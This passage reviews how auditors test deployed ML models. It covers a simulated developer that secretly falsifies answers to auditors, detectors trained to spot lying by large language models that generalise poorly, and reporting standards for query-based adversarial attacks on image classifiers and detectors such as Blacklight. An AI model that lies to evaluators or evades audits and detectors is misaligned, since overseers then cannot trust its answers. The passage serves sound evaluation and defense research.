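Query audits show how a system behaves in practice only if the developer gives the auditor the same answers it would give a customer. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior. In a later experiment on this problem, Cen, Goyal and Ho trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes secretly returned the answer to a different input. A detector given only the queries and predicted labels did no better than chance at spotting the false answers, however many queries it used. Access to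 the scores and the network's hidden layers improved detection.

An auditor without that access could send the same inputs from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. The comparison wouldn't expose a developer who could recognise the test inputs wherever they came from.

For other questions, access made less difference. Goyal and colleagues also estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people. More queries usually improved the estimates much more than access to hidden layers did, because the difference is a property of the classifiers' answers. In a third experiment, they trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. But even detectors with full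 access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, so access to a model's internals doesn't remove the problem of failures that the tester didn't anticipate.

An operator's defenses against attackers can also hinder auditors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that safety filters can hide what a model can do, and that rate limits can keep evaluators from collecting enough data for statistically significant results. A detector like Blacklight would refuse many of the queries in an ordinary robustness test. An operator could solve this by giving auditors two accounts, one with the defenses on and one with them off. Comparing the results would also show how much the defenses contribute.

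### What a sound report should state

A report on a query defense should specify what the simulated attacker knew and could see. Suya and colleagues recommend stating whether the attacker can send queries before the final attempt, what the answers contain, how much training data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's. Without these details, comparisons between attacks can be very unfair.

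An attack called ODS-RGF looked more efficient than Square Attack, averaging 1,242 queries compared with 2,317. But ODS-RGF also used four substitute models. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same models, computing transfer attacks first and querying only for the images where those failed. Square Attack then needed 117 queries.

The report should also include attacks that ignore some of the available information. In a test where the service returned the top label and its score, a label-only attack mostly outperformed Suya and colleagues' best score-based attack.

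An evaluation should report the perturbation budget, the query limit and the number of restarts, and show how the success rate changes as the attack runs longer. If the rate is still rising at the end, the test stopped too early. Suya and colleagues found that one targeted transfer attack succeeded less than 20% of the time at the usual number of steps, but nearly 80% of the time when run for more steps.

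Here is an invented example of a useful result. Testers who know how a detector works, but not its random salts, tune five attacks against it on one set of pictures. They then run the attacks on 300 other pictures, chosen randomly from ImageNet, at ε = 0.05 with up to 10,000 queries per attack. No attack succeeds on any picture, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the five attacks' combined success rate is 1%. With the detector switched off, they succeed on 290 of the 300. Without this last figure, a reader couldn't tell a strong defense from weak attacks, which was the problem with the annealing attack on Dashed Line Defense.

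The report should add the detector's false positive rate on the service's real traffic, because a detector that refuses everything would also stop all five attacks. It should also include transfer attacks computed on substitutes with and without a similar defense and, where possible, white-box attacks on the model behind the detector. If the white-box attacks succeed on most pictures, the detector may still make query attacks harder, but the operator will know what to expect if the weights leak. If the testers couldn't get the weights, the report should say so and not claim that the model has few adversarial examples.
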